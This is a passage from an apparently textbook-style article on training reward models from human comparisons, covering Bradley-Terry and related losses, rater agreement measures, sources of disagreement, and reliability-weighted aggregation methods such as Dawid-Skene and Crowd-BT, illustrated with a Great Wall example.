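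Christiano and colleagues used regularisation and also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, reasoning that people make some mistakes even when one option is far better. The predicted chance of a choice then stays between 5% and 95%, so one careless click cannot produce an enormous loss. For the Great Wall split, the fitted gap would rise slightly, from 0.405 to 0.45, because the formula treats some of the votes for B as random clicks, even though the two raters who chose B were right.

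### What a score means

Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so scores of 0.405 and 0 are equivalent to 100.405 and 100. Neither pair measures how good the answers are. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all the scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged 0.

Because raters compare answers to the same question, a developer could even add a different constant to the scores for each question without changing the fit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes more generally that different rewards can give exactly the same choice probabilities. A poem that scores 5 therefore isn't necessarily better than an answer about the Great Wall that scores 2. Wang and colleagues found that scores from their best HelpSteer2 reward model ranged from −33.5 to 2.65 on a standard test, and they warn against reading any of them in isolation.

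In practice, scores may still be somewhat comparable across questions. *Llama 2* reports that when Meta had three raters mark the quality of individual answers from one to seven, the average reward rose with the mark. This is probably because the same parameters score answers to every question, but the loss does not ensure it.

### Ties, strong choices and rankings

A tie enters the loss as a 50% label for each answer, which pulls the two scores together. Christiano and colleagues used this label for clips that raters called equally good, and left out pairs that raters said they could not compare. OpenAI encouraged InstructGPT's raters to mark similar answers as ties, but dropped the ties before training the reward model. A 50% label is the same whether every rater found the answers equal or half were certain that A was better and half were certain that B was.

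Several developers have tried to use the strength of a choice as well as its direction. For Llama 2, Meta's raters marked the better answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or only negligibly better. The researchers subtracted a margin, m, from the score gap, with a larger m for stronger choices:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

With a margin of 1, an answer that already leads by 1 has the same loss that level scores would have without a margin, so training keeps widening the gap. A gap of 1 therefore no longer means a 73% chance of winning. *Llama 2* reports that the margin improved accuracy on pairs with clearly different answers but also pushed the scores into two separate clusters. The researchers noted that this could be a problem because some reinforcement learning algorithms are sensitive to how rewards are distributed. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3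 after finding that it helped less as the company collected more data (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

Margins must also be on a common scale. *UltraFeedback* (2023), a project built on ratings from an AI model, calculated each margin as the difference between two answers' ratings. It rescaled the margins to between 0 and 1 because the datasets it combined used different rating scales.

Wang and colleagues multiplied the whole loss by the strength of the choice, so that "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better". If the three raters who chose A found it slightly better and the two who chose B found it much better, the total weights would be 3 for A and 6 for B. The fitted gap would be ln(3/6) = −0.69, so B, the correct answer, would score higher. This works only if people who know the truth feel more strongly than people who believe the legend. It also requires the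 developer to keep all five ratings, whereas Wang and colleagues combined the ratings for each pair first.

A ranking of K answers, such as those from InstructGPT's raters, contains K(K−1)/2 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, because each answer appeared in up to eight pairs and the pairs from one ranking were closely related. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a question together and dividing the loss by the number of pairs, so that a question with nine answers counted no more than one with four. Grouping the pairs also saved computing time, because the reward model processed each answer only once.

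Llama 3's raters sometimes produced a third answer by editing the one they had chosen. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* ranks the edited answer first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. This has an advantage over an ordinary comparison for factual questions, because if both chatbot answers are false, a rater who knows the facts can correct one of them and the corrected answer ranks first.

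The Plackett-Luce model handles a ranking without splitting it into pairs. It treats the ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best of all the answers, then the best of those left, and so on. Suppose the chatbot also produced answer C, a correct no with an explanation. The probability that a rater ranks them C, A, B is:

e^(r_C) / (e^(r_C) + e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) × e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

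With scores of 1 for C, 0.405 for A and 0 for B, the probability of ranking C first, A second and B third is 0.52 × 0.60, or about 31%. With only two answers, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Splitting the same ranking into pairs would treat it as three separate pieces of evidence, although the rater made only two choices.

### Predicting ratings instead of choices

A reward model can also learn from the marks raters give to single answers. In regression, the developer trains the model to predict each mark and penalises the square of the error. The HelpSteer2 raters had both marked and compared the same answers, so Wang and colleagues could test the two approaches on matched data. They started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model each time and evaluated the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a public test with 2,985 pairs of answers.

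| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness marks | 93.0 |
| Regression on five qualities | 92.4 |
| Bradley-Terry, direction of choice only | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression first, then strength-weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between regression and Bradley-Terry matters little as long as training makes full use of what raters recorded. But the margin version was also trained with the strength ratings and gained nothing overall, so how the loss uses them matters too. These differences are small and come from one test and fewer than 7,000 training pairs. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) tried several alternative losses and found that the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss gave the best balance across RewardBench's four categories.

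Regression produces scores that are easier to interpret. A predicted mark of 4 on HelpSteer2's scale means perfectly helpful, whatever the question, so a developer can use the marks to filter out poor answers. But regression brings back the problem of strict and lenient raters, which comparisons avoid. It doesn't protect against shared mistakes either, since a rater who believes the legend about the wall will give answer A a high mark.

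### Assumptions behind a single score

*From Approximation to Emergence* describes the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process. The model can be useful without being literally true, but three of its assumptions affect how trustworthy the scores are.

The model assumes that all raters share the same scale, so each of the five has a 60% chance of choosing A. More likely, three believe the legend and would always choose A, while two know it is false and would always choose B. The model fits the same gap of 0.405 in both cases. It has no term for how reliable each rater is, but a later section discusses adding one.

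The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that choices are transitive: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. The formula also determines how often. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A must beat C 69% of the time. Groups of raters can break this rule even when each person is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks the answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The model fits these votes best by giving all three answers the same score. It then predicts a 50% chance for every pair, although the winning answer in each pair actually gets 67% of the votes.

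In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert argues that individuals can also be inconsistent, because their choices change over time and depend on how the options are presented. He notes that RLHF relies on a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that a single number can represent a person's choices if those choices meet certain conditions. In his view, essentially none of the conditions hold for the choices used in RLHF. That is a strong claim, and a reward model can still predict most choices when the conditions hold only roughly. The single number is least reliable when answers differ in several ways at once, such as when one is true but dull and another is false but engaging.

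The third assumption is that noise depends only on the score gap. In practice, it also depends on how hard an error is to notice. Almost every rater would reject an answer that says 2 + 2 = 5, but many would accept one that says the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Both answers are wrong, yet the first would score far below a correct answer, while the second might score above one. Score gaps therefore partly measure how easily raters notice an error. For the errors people most need help with, the gap can be smallest, or the wrong answer can even score higher.

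Chess ratings use the same formula but with better data. Chess players meet many opponents, and each new game can correct earlier errors in their ratings, whereas a pair of chatbot answers may get only one judgment. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that learning from a fixed collection of comparisons may lose this ability to correct errors.

### What test accuracy measures

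Developers test a reward model on comparisons kept out of training. Its test accuracy is the share of those comparisons in which the rater's chosen answer has the higher score. Inconsistent choices limit this accuracy. On the Great Wall pair, a reward model does best by scoring A higher, but this still wrongly predicts the choices of two out of five raters.

The rate at which raters agree gives a rough idea of how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair of answers were equally contentious, raters would typically split 84% to 16%, and a perfect reward model would predict 84% of their choices. If raters were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, it would predict only about 73%. Ouyang and colleagues divided the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and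 tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for raters whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% for the others. The agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell whether those figures are close to the best possible or more than ten points below it.

A reward model's accuracy also depends on how different the answers are. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of choices when raters had called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% when the difference was negligible or the rater was unsure, and it averaged 63.2% on that test. As the chatbot improved, raters saw more pairs that were hard to tell apart, so a lower average did not necessarily mean a worse reward model. But accuracy was still rising with more training data, which suggests that inconsistent raters were not the only limit.

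A reward model's test accuracy measures only how often it agrees with raters, who may reward a confident wrong answer, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. Even a very high accuracy would therefore not show that the model can tell true answers from false ones. Many choices also have nothing to do with truth. When Meta compared Llama 2 with ChatGPT on factual questions, raters sometimes chose Llama 2's answer for its style when both answers were correct. Meta's researchers cautioned that the results did not indicate how often either chatbot made things up. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if all the rejected answers are obviously bad, the data may teach preferences about format but not subtle truthfulness.

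Public tests have a similar weakness, although RewardBench includes pairs of correct and incorrect answers in mathematics and programming. Wang and colleagues looked at why a rival reward model from the Skywork project beat theirs in one category. On the parts where people had supplied the right answers, the two models scored within 2.2 points of each other. On the parts that relied on GPT-4's judgments, Skywork's model led by 10.8 to 19.2 points, possibly because its training data also included GPT-4's judgments. Lambert calls accuracy on such tests "a proxy for a proxy", because developers ultimately care about how the trained chatbot behaves.

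Measuring a reward model's accuracy by its agreement with raters can penalise truthfulness. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 test comparisons are between a true answer and a false one, and raters choose the false answer in 40 of them. Two reward models predict the other 900 choices perfectly. One also matches the raters' choices on these 100 and scores 100%, while the other always prefers the true answer and scores 96%. A developer who selected the more accurate model would get the one that scores the false answer higher in 40 comparisons.

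## How often raters disagree, and why

Two raters who compare the same pair of chatbot answers typically agree between half and three-quarters of the time. A reward model also learns from their disagreements, so it matters whether these come from mistakes or differences in taste.

### Agreement rates and corrections for chance

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two raters make the same choice. With more than two raters, it is the average over all pairs of raters. The five raters in the Great Wall example form ten pairs. In three of these pairs both raters chose the false answer A, and in one both chose the correct answer B, so the agreement rate is 4 out of 10, or 40%.

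Raters who tossed coins would still agree on half of all two-way choices. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two raters, removes the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If two raters each choose the first answer half the time, then by chance they would both choose the first answer 25% of the time and both choose the second another 25%, so p_e is 0.5. If they actually agree on 73% of comparisons, kappa is (0.73 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.46.

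Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend it when each rater has seen only some of the items, as is usual in large comparison projects. On a graded scale, alpha and weighted kappa can also treat slightly different ratings as less of a disagreement than opposite choices.

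Kappa can fall to zero when almost every rating is the same, even if the raters nearly always agree. Two raters for *PairPref* (2026) checked 200 pairs of test questions. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. But chance agreement was also 99.5%, which made kappa zero. Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula but calculates chance agreement, p_e, as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of one label. For these ratings, AC1 is 0.995. Choices between two answers rarely have this problem if the developer shuffles the order, since neither position should win nearly every time.

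None of these measures shows whether raters are right. Suppose a question has a correct answer, and two raters err independently and equally often. If each is right with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

This gives p = 0.84, so each rater is right about 84% of the time. The equation has another solution, 0.16, because two people who are usually wrong also agree often. Raters' errors are also not always independent. If both raters learned the legend about the wall at school, they can agree completely and both be wrong.

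Strict instructions can also raise agreement without improving the ratings. Kraus and Kroll describe how UCLA researchers classified television violence under rules that produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

### Reported agreement rates

Published agreement rates are hard to compare because researchers count ties differently. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs from Anthropic's public comparison data, two students per pair. The students agreed on 59% of pairs when a tie matched only another tie, and on 81% when a tie counted as agreeing with any judgment.

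Ties can also make disagreement look stronger than it is. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compares trained in-house raters with an external group on 209 pairs. The two groups agreed on 70% and chose opposite winners on only 4.5%. On the rest, one group chose a winner and the other called a tie.

How often raters disagree also depends on the material they compare. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) reused Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit summaries. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined MultiPref, a public collection of 10,461 comparisons, each rated by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. *AttuneBench* (2026) covers emotional conversations, where it may be unclear what a better reply would be. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) cites the rate at which Anthropic's researchers agreed with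 the company's raters.

| Comparisons | Agreement rate | Treatment of ties | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts, 2020 | 72% | Two-way choice | Gooding and Mansoor |
| WebGPT answers, 2021 | 73% | A tie against a winner counts as half | Nakano and colleagues |
| Anthropic's data, researchers against raters, 2022 | 63% | No ties allowed | Wu |
| In-house against external raters, 2024 | 70% | A tie must match a tie | *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* |
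| MultiPref, one expert against another, 2024 | 49.9% | A tie must match a tie | Jha |
| Anthropic's data, graduate students, 2025 | 59% or 81% | A tie must match a tie, or agrees with anything | Dsouza and Kovatchev |
| Emotional conversations, 2026 | 49% to 63% | Two-way choice | *AttuneBench* |

The lowest agreement for the emotional conversations, a kappa of −0.02, is no better than chance. MultiPref's 49.9% agreement is better than it looks, because raters choosing at random among three options would agree only about a third of the time.

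### Slips, knowledge, vagueness, taste and values

Some pairs are hard to tell apart. Gooding and Mansoor report that the researchers on the Reddit project agreed about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from the same model, and about 80% of the time when comparing a human-written summary with one from a weaker model. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Much of their disagreement must therefore have come from problems that discussion can settle, such as an overlooked detail or a different reading of the criteria, although some researchers may also have given way to their colleagues.

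Raters can overlook details because they don't read everything. de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, showed 300 crowdworkers blurred text that became readable only under the mouse pointer. The crowdworkers were more likely to skip the later parts of answers, where a false claim could go unread. Those who re-read an answer agreed with other raters more often. Agreement was lower when reading times were longer, probably because people spend longer on difficult choices.

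Raters sometimes disagree because they lack the knowledge to judge an answer, and reading more carefully won't fix that. For example, a rater can read all of answer A and still not know how wide the Great Wall is.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of disagreements with other causes. A request to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server was vague, so one chatbot described itself as a server and another imitated the command line. Asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one chatbot wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and which answer is better depends on how much detail the reader wants. When a user asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one answer listed some and the other said physical discipline was not acceptable, so the choice between them depended on the rater's values.

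To find out how common each cause is, Zhang and colleagues used MultiPref and the individual ratings behind HelpSteer2, including those that NVIDIA had filtered out. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about the winner, but left out pairs where every rating was a tie or a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. They then sorted samples of the diverging pairs by cause.

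| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the chatbot's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
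| Invented claims, broken output and other errors | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than mistakes by raters. Their figures show that style is involved in many disputes, but a difference in length does not prove that length decided the choice. Errors in the answers were also involved in nearly a quarter of the HelpSteer2 cases. Raters may have missed those errors or disagreed about how much they mattered. Any false claims the researchers didn't notice would be missing from the count.

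Later work suggests that disagreement depends heavily on who is rating and how the developer asks the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same students judge the same answers twice, once by comparing them in pairs and once by rating each answer separately. The correlation between the two sets of disagreements was only 0.2, although any pairs that were ambiguous in themselves should have divided the students both times.

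Jha looked at the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two groups still differed on 23.6% of them and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Careless clicks are unlikely to explain these differences, because both people in each group gave the same verdict. The experts may have caught errors that the crowdworkers missed, or they may have applied different standards. Hiring experts doesn't settle every comparison, since two experts on the same pair disagreed half the time.

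### The same rater on a second showing

Raters sometimes change their choice when they see the same pair again, which suggests that knowledge and taste are not the only causes of disagreement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first rated one answer much better and 58.6% when they had rated it slightly better.

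A switch from a winner to "about the same" counted as a change, so the rate of outright reversals was probably below 32%. With so few participants, the 68% could easily be off by ten points. Still, they changed their own choices about as often as different raters disagree with each other in many projects. Some disagreement between two raters must therefore come from choices that neither would reliably repeat.

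Raters seem more consistent when the question is narrower. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two answers were instead of which was better. Their judgments were highly stable when they later saw the same pairs in reverse order.

Wu tested whether raters would notice if someone changed their choice. He had 50 people choose between chatbot answers and then justify each choice on a new page. In 200 cases, the page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants didn't object in 91% of these cases. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. After the swap, the participant praised an answer that described Lucifer as a planet, calling it specific and accurate.

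This shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of why somebody chose an answer. It does not show that 91% of choices are arbitrary, because the page did not put the two answers side by side, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, though they rarely objected at the time.

### Choices without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should ask whether raters have a preference at all before deciding how to combine their choices. They draw on decades of survey research, including the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many had no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Raters face similar pressure because, according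 to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), human comparison data rarely includes an option to express indifference.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response:

- A non-attitude has no preference behind it. One rater marked the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.
- A constructed preference forms on the spot, from whatever seems important at the time. A rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced once and evasive the next time.
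- A measurement artifact comes from a confusing task or careless reading. A chatbot that merely repeated the user's words received a 47 and a 1.
- A genuine preference tends to stay the same over time and when the wording changes.

They classified 44 cases from the PRISM dataset in which a rater had given the same answer marks at least 15 points apart. They judged 57% to be non-attitudes, 32% constructed preferences, 9% artifacts and 2% genuine but unsettled preferences. They selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The raters were also marking single answers instead of comparing two, and someone who doesn't know what mark an answer deserves may still reliably prefer it to a much worse one.

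The argument is stronger where inconsistency biases the results in one direction. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the more consistent raters gave ratings about 13 points higher on average. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of this could be due to the scale, because random ratings average around 50 and so lower the average for requests that careful raters place near 100. But collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't remove the bias.

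Random choices distort comparisons less. Suppose half the raters choose at random and the other half always choose answer B, which is correct. B wins 75% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry model still scores it higher, by ln 3 (about 1.1). Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses one answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that can be worth training on. They also say that many comparisons between answers that clearly differ in quality probably reflect stable preferences.

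Several experiments suggest that noisy choices are useful when combined. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its ratings into random halves and found that the halves' overall preferences matched closely, with a reliability of about 0.97. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of raters agreed only 56% of the time about which argument was more persuasive, with an alpha of 0.12. A language model's choices still matched the majority 72% of the time, so the majority's choices were not random.

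Wu found that reversing 10% of the choices in a training set lowered a reward model's test accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving when about 16% of choices were wrong for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Reversing choices on the closest pairs did far more harm than reversing the same number of easy ones, and real raters are most likely to waver on close pairs.

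Raters' combined choices can be highly reliable and still be inaccurate. If most raters believe the legend about the Great Wall, two random halves of them will both prefer answer A. A ranking can also stay the same when the results of individual comparisons change. Jha found that crowdworkers and experts ranked six chatbots in the same order despite choosing different winners on many pairs. He estimated that with ten chatbots, switching groups would have an 86% chance of changing the order. Reward models train on the individual comparisons, so changes in those results can affect them even when the ranking is stable.

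### Telling a dispute of fact from one of taste

The agreement rate alone is a poor guide to which disputes are factual, because it can be similar for objective and subjective questions. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), researchers divided comparisons into objective and subjective ones, and people then rated them again. The new choices matched the original ones on 81% of the objective comparisons and 76% of the subjective ones.

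A developer can ask raters for their reasons. After each choice, participants in de Langis and colleagues' study picked a reason from a short list that included "More Accurate" and "More Concise". If both sides of the Great Wall split picked "More Accurate", they would be disagreeing about a fact, and at least one side would be wrong. If the raters who chose A picked "More Concise", they might have different tastes or have missed the error. Wu's experiment is a reason to treat such explanations only as clues.

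A more direct approach is to ask raters about accuracy separately, much as WebGPT's raters judged support. The question "Does answer A contain a false claim?" has one correct reply, whatever the rater thinks of the answer's style. Kraus and Kroll advise treating disagreement as noise when a task has an observable answer, and keeping it as data when the answer depends on people's beliefs and experience. If most answers contain no false claims, AC1 will be more informative than kappa about agreement on this question.

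Raters may still answer a question about accuracy incorrectly, so the developer also needs to check a sample against reliable sources. If a random sample of 100 split pairs contains 30 factual disputes, the share among all split pairs is probably between 21% and 39%. The developer should also check some unanimous pairs, because raters who all believe the same legend will not disagree about it.

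## Combining raters when one answer is right

The question of whether a person on the Moon could see the Great Wall has one right answer. For comparisons like this, a developer can treat the five raters' choices as fallible evidence and work out which answer they best support. A three-to-two vote for answer A is then only evidence that A is correct, and possibly weak evidence. Most available methods correct errors that raters make independently but fail when raters make the same error.

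### Majority vote and Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the first theorem about such votes in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it covers majority votes between two options. It assumes that voters are competent, meaning each is more likely to be right than wrong, and that their votes are independent, so one person's error doesn't make another's more likely. If both assumptions hold, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

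Suppose five raters are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

If a persuasive error means each rater is right only 40% of the time, the same formula gives 0.32, and adding more raters lowers that figure further.

| Number of raters | Majority right if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
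|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

Even competent raters may not answer independently. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time when working alone, but 30% of the time copies the answer from the same popular web page. When that page is wrong, each rater is right only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so the majority vote of a large group will probably be wrong.

Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, call the theorem's near-certainty for large juries unrealistic because jurors usually see the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors doesn't help. Even a huge jury can at best read the evidence correctly. When raters all search the same web, their combined accuracy is limited by how often the pages they find are right.

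Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the two premises, independence and competence, are also in tension. For example, raters might be right 80% of the time on three-quarters of questions and 40% of the time on the rest, which involve popular errors, for an average of 70%. Their votes may be independent within each type of question, but they are no longer competent on the misleading ones. A majority of five would then be right 79% of the time overall, rather than the 84% expected if each rater independently had a 70% chance of being right on every question. A huge crowd would be right 75% of the time, because it would get every ordinary question right and every misleading one wrong.

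### Weighting raters by reliability

A majority vote gives a careful historian and a hurried guesser equal weight. Suppose the developer knows that the two raters who chose B are each right 90% of the time on factual comparisons, and the three who chose A are each right 60% of the time. Before seeing the votes, the developer considers both answers equally likely to be correct.

If B is correct, the two raters who chose it were right and the other three were wrong. The probability of this is 0.9² × 0.4³. If A is correct, it is 0.1² × 0.6³. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds:

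(0.9/0.1)² ÷ (0.6/0.4)³ = 81/3.375 = 24

The odds are 24 to 1 in favour of B, a probability of 0.96, even though B lost the vote.

Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted vote in which each rater's weight is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of comparisons that rater gets right. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, so one of the better raters counts as much as five or six of the others. An ordinary majority vote of these five people would be right 88% of the time, slightly less often than either of the two best raters alone. The weighted vote would be right 93% of the time.

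The result depends heavily on the reliability figures. If the raters who chose B are right only 70% of the time, the odds fall to 1.6 to 1. The result also depends on whether the raters judged independently. If both raters who chose B relied on the same debunking article, and all three who chose A relied on the same schoolbook, their five choices count as only two independent judgments. With the original reliability figures, the odds for B are then 9/1.5, or 6 to 1.

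### Finding out who is reliable

A developer can measure a rater's reliability by mixing in test questions with known answers. A short test gives only a rough estimate. A rater who gets 18 out of 20 right could plausibly have a true accuracy from 70% to 97%, while 180 out of 200 narrows the range to between 85% and 93%. The questions must also resemble the real work. A rater who knows every capital city may still believe popular misconceptions, so a test meant to catch shared errors needs to ask about them.

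Reliability can also be estimated without an answer key, by looking at how often raters agree. If errors are independent, two raters who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of two-way choices. Either of them agrees with a rater who is right 60% of the time on 58%. Subtracting the share of disagreements from the share of agreements gives margins of 0.64 and 0.16. Each margin is the product of the two raters' values of 2p − 1. For one of the 90% raters, the three margins among these three people give:

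(2p − 1)² = 0.64 × 0.16 / 0.16 = 0.64

So p is either 0.9 or 0.1. To choose between them, the developer has to assume that most raters are right more often than wrong.

The Dawid-Skene algorithm, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, applies the same idea to many raters who have each judged only some of the items. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use it for comparisons between chatbot answers. A typical run has four steps:

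1. Give every comparison a provisional true result, which can be A, B or a tie. The majority's choice is a common starting point.
2. For each rater, count how often they reported A, B or a tie when the provisional result was A, when it was B and when it was a tie. This table, called a confusion matrix, can show habits as well as accuracy, such as calling a tie to avoid committing. Also count how common each result is overall.
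3. Recalculate each comparison. For each possible result, multiply its overall frequency by the probability that each rater would have reported what they did. Then scale the three products so that they add up to 1. With equal frequencies, no ties and the reliabilities above, this is the 24-to-1 calculation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle. A comparison that is 96% likely to be B now counts as 0.96 of a B in the raters' tables.

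Each round fits the recorded choices at least as well as the last, but the process can settle on a solution that isn't the best available, so the starting point matters. The *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) started the algorithm from 400 items that people had already labelled. Its two "raters" were language models classifying comments in computer code.

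Shared errors can lead the method to give more weight to the less accurate raters. Suppose a large batch of comparisons concerns popular legends, and the same three raters believe most of them. Those three will agree with one another repeatedly, so the algorithm may estimate that they are right 90% of the time and the two better-informed raters only 60%. The odds on the Great Wall pair then become 9³/1.5², or 324 to 1 in favour of the false answer. A plain majority vote would also have chosen the false answer, but only by three votes to two.

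Some items are harder than others, which the basic algorithm ignores. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, in which the chance that a rater is right depends on the rater's ability, α, multiplied by the item's easiness, β:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(αβ))

A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on a question with an easiness of 1, and 55% of the time when the easiness is 0.1. A negative easiness would describe a misleading question, which able raters get wrong more often than weak ones. But votes alone can't identify such questions. Reversing both the true answer and the sign of the easiness gives the same vote probabilities, so "A is right and the question is easy" fits the votes as well as "B is right and the question is misleading".

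Ghafouri and colleagues suggest measuring whether raters agree with themselves. Their reliability score combines a rater's consistency over time, across wordings and option orders, and between related questions. The developer then multiplies each rater's part of the reward model's loss by that score. This reduces the influence of people who answer at random, but someone who has long believed the legend will choose A every time and receive a perfect score for consistency.

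### Crowd-BT

A developer can also estimate reliability while fitting the scores, instead of cleaning up the choices first. Crowd-BT, published by Chen and colleagues in 2013, adds a reliability parameter to the Bradley-Terry model for each rater. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) uses it as a baseline for ranking items from crowdworkers' choices. The parameter η runs from 0 to 1:

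P(rater k chooses A) = η_k σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − η_k) σ(r_B − r_A)

A rater with η = 1 follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. A rater with η = 0.5 chooses at random, so their choices have no effect on the scores. A rater with η = 0 tends to choose the lower-scoring answer, and the model counts their choices in reverse.

If η is 0.9 for the two raters who chose B in the Great Wall pair and 0.6 for the three who chose A, B's lead grows without limit. Chen and colleagues prevent this by adding a virtual item that has one win and one loss against every real item, as judged by a perfect virtual rater. With these extra comparisons, B leads by about 0.90, whereas the plain Bradley-Terry model had A ahead by 0.405.

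In practice the developer doesn't know η and estimates it together with the scores, so the estimate measures how well a rater's choices fit everyone else's. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a test of emotion recognition built partly on people's comparisons, warns that its version of η is a model estimate and not an independent measure of accuracy. It also estimates a separate η for each quality being judged. Separate estimates for each subject would suit chatbot raters, since someone reliable on tax law may be unreliable on medicine.

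Other models give each rater a precision, which multiplies the gap between the two answers' scores. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares several of these models with Crowd-BT. A rater with very low precision chooses almost at random and has little influence. As with Crowd-BT, a group that shares a false belief can look precise because its members' choices are consistent with one another.

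### Tests with simulated and real raters

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) tested reliability weighting on simulated robots that learn to walk or run. The raters were simulated too, so the researchers knew the correct choice for every pair of clips. The researchers set most of the raters' error rates between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% seen in an earlier study with people. All the raters judged every pair.

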